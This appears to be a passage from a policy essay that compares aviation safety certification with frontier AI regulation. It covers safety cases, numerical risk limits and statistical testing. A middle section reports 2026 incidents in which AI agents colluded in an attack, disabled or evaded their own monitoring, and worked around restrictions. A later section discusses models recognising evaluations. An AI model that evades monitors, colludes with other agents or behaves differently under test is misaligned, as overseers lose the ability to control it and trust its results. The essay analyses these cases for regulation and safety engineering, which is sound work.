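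The 200 deaths in the chest pain example would not qualify under SB 53, because they would happen one at a time and bad medical advice is not on the list. A legislator could reasonably argue that SB 53 was written for disasters and that health law should cover other harms, but health law depends on an intended use, which the chatbot's developer never declared.

### How the frameworks compare with aviation's chain

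| Step in aviation | Nearest step for a frontier model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List how each function could fail | Choose a few catastrophic risks to track | Common uses with ordinary but fatal errors |
| Rate the severity of each failure | Set capability thresholds | Grades for harm below the catastrophic |
| Set a maximum probability | Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A failure rate |
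| Apply the objectives for that assurance level | Apply the safeguards for that threshold | Detailed objectives shared by all developers, with independent checks |
| Obtain a regulator's approval | Decide on release within the company | Independent certification |
| Report problems and carry out compulsory fixes | Monitor use and report serious incidents | An investigator with technical staff and access to evidence |

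The second row doesn't show that aircraft engineers rate what happens when a function fails, whereas a model that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous because it works. Its developer therefore needs assurance mainly for the safeguards around the model, such as filters and access controls. Aviation's method could apply quite directly to these safeguards, because a filter has a defined function that can fail.

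The missing failure rate is understandable, since regulators derived aviation's targets from decades of accidents and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The lack of independent certification is harder to excuse. Government institutes and private evaluators test some models before release, but generally they do this by agreement and cannot refuse approval. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. This power is closer to an airworthiness directive than to a certificate, because models do not need the Commission's approval before release.

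### Isolation, monitoring and stopping in 2026

Most of these rules focus on release, but several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or using models themselves. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A risk estimate that assumed each agent acted alone would have been badly wrong, for the same reason that it is wrong to treat two copies of a pedestrian detector as independent.

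OpenAI's monitoring of its agents also had gaps. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that two researchers with deep access had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When their testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, though it has since begun monitoring them for its most capable models. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Runtime assurance depends on a monitor that the advanced function cannot change, but these agents had access to their monitors.

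In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction that an agent can work around is only an instruction, so a reliable fallback has to stop the agent from outside, for example by cutting its network connection. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

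Anthropic's suspension resembles aviation's restrictions on test flights. American rules confine these flights to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, because nobody yet knows how the aircraft will behave. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule this specific. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.

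Isolation also makes a test less realistic. An agent may behave differently on the live internet than on a copy of it, so developers eventually need some live testing. They could restore access in steps, as in trials of medical AI, starting with a few websites whose owners have agreed.

### The case for borrowing more

Safety cases are the easiest practice to borrow because they require neither a fixed probability nor a long accident record. A developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon and support this with test results. If the same tests later show that the model can, the developer has to replace that claim with one about safeguards.

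Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases assume a stable design with known ways to fail. Developers of modern AI often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may have no correct answers to test against, and a supplier may update the model without consulting the product's owner. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for these situations. Developers can use one to argue by comparison, and might claim, for example, that people with chest pain do no worse with a chatbot than with a web search. Another links the safety case to test results and monitoring so that the case is updated as the model changes. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake costs money, so they have not yet shown that the templates are adequate for systems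 whose mistakes can kill people.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for graded certification of AI agents, modelled on aviation and cars. It surveys power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in all four, including a lack of standard safety tests and weak human oversight, and concludes that one framework could serve every field. Common tests and vocabulary would save effort, but the severity of errors would still have to be assessed separately in each field, since the same wrong command might delay a calculation in one and black out a city in another.

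A regulator could also set numerical limits. By coincidence, SB 53's figure of more than 50 people is close to the one in HSE's limit on societal risk, 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more. (SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths.) By the rule of three, nobody could confirm that rate from experience without about 15,000 years free of such accidents. A developer would have to estimate it from separate steps instead:

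yearly risk = chance of a serious attempt × chance the safeguards fail × chance the attempt then succeeds

If the three chances are 1 in 10, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit. If the chance of a serious attempt is instead 1 in 2, the risk is 1 in 2,000 and the model fails. The developer can partly measure the second number, but the other two are judgements. Writing the numbers down would still let critics see which guess decides the result, which they can't learn from a statement that the risk is "low". If ten developers each just met the limit, the total risk would be about 1 in 500 a year, so a regulator would also need a limit for the whole industry.

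Statistical certification works better for narrow questions. A company could give its chatbot 3,000 varied descriptions of heart attacks. If the chatbot advised emergency care every time, the rule of three would put its failure rate on such descriptions below 1 in 1,000. For that estimate to apply to real use, the descriptions would have to resemble what frightened people type. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Medical answers may vary less with wording, but a test with only one phrasing for each case could not show whether they do.

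### Objections and replies

Critics can argue that severity tiers make no sense for a product with no fixed use. A single model might write a poem, check a contract and advise a heart patient within a minute. If every use had to meet the standard for the most dangerous one, developers would have to spend far too much on safety assurance for poems. A standard based on the average use would leave the patient unprotected.

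But a developer can grade a model's uses instead of the model itself. It can use its records to list the common topics on which a wrong answer could kill, and set stricter requirements for those. For example, a separate program could recognise a description of chest pain and trigger tested advice. If it sent everyone in the earlier example to hospital, 9.8 million of them a year would not have had a heart attack, though some would have other serious conditions. The developer would therefore need to choose and justify acceptable rates of both false alarms and missed emergencies. The list would still omit rare uses, so this approach works better for known dangers such as chest pain than for dangers nobody has thought of.

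Misuse is a harder problem because failure rates are calculated on the assumption that errors are accidental. If a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, someone who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then share it with others. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate for this reason. Developers can instead measure how much time and skill experts need to defeat a safeguard, and how quickly the company notices and repairs the gap. These measures are not probabilities, but they allow comparison between products and could serve as requirements for different tiers.

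When a model can recognise tests, their results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in normal use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish evaluations from real use well above chance. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 test cases and behaves better in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about normal use, so a perfect result supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that all 3,000 cases would have supported. The developer may not know which 300 they are. Building tests from records of real use helps, as does monitoring after release. Mistakes caused by missing medical knowledge should appear whether or not the model recognises the test. For deliberate sabotage or deception, test results need other support, such as evidence that safeguards work even if the model tries to get around them.

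Finally, developers replace models within months, while aviation's committees have spent years on one draft standard. A model could be replaced before a regulator had finished certifying it. Approving the tests and pass marks in advance, as the FDA does, would avoid much of this delay, and companies that build medical products could insist on a fixed version of the model. Rerunning 3,000 descriptions of heart attacks on a new model should take an afternoon at most, so frequent releases are no reason to skip that check. But a study of what real patients do with the answers can take many months, and the model may have been replaced by then.
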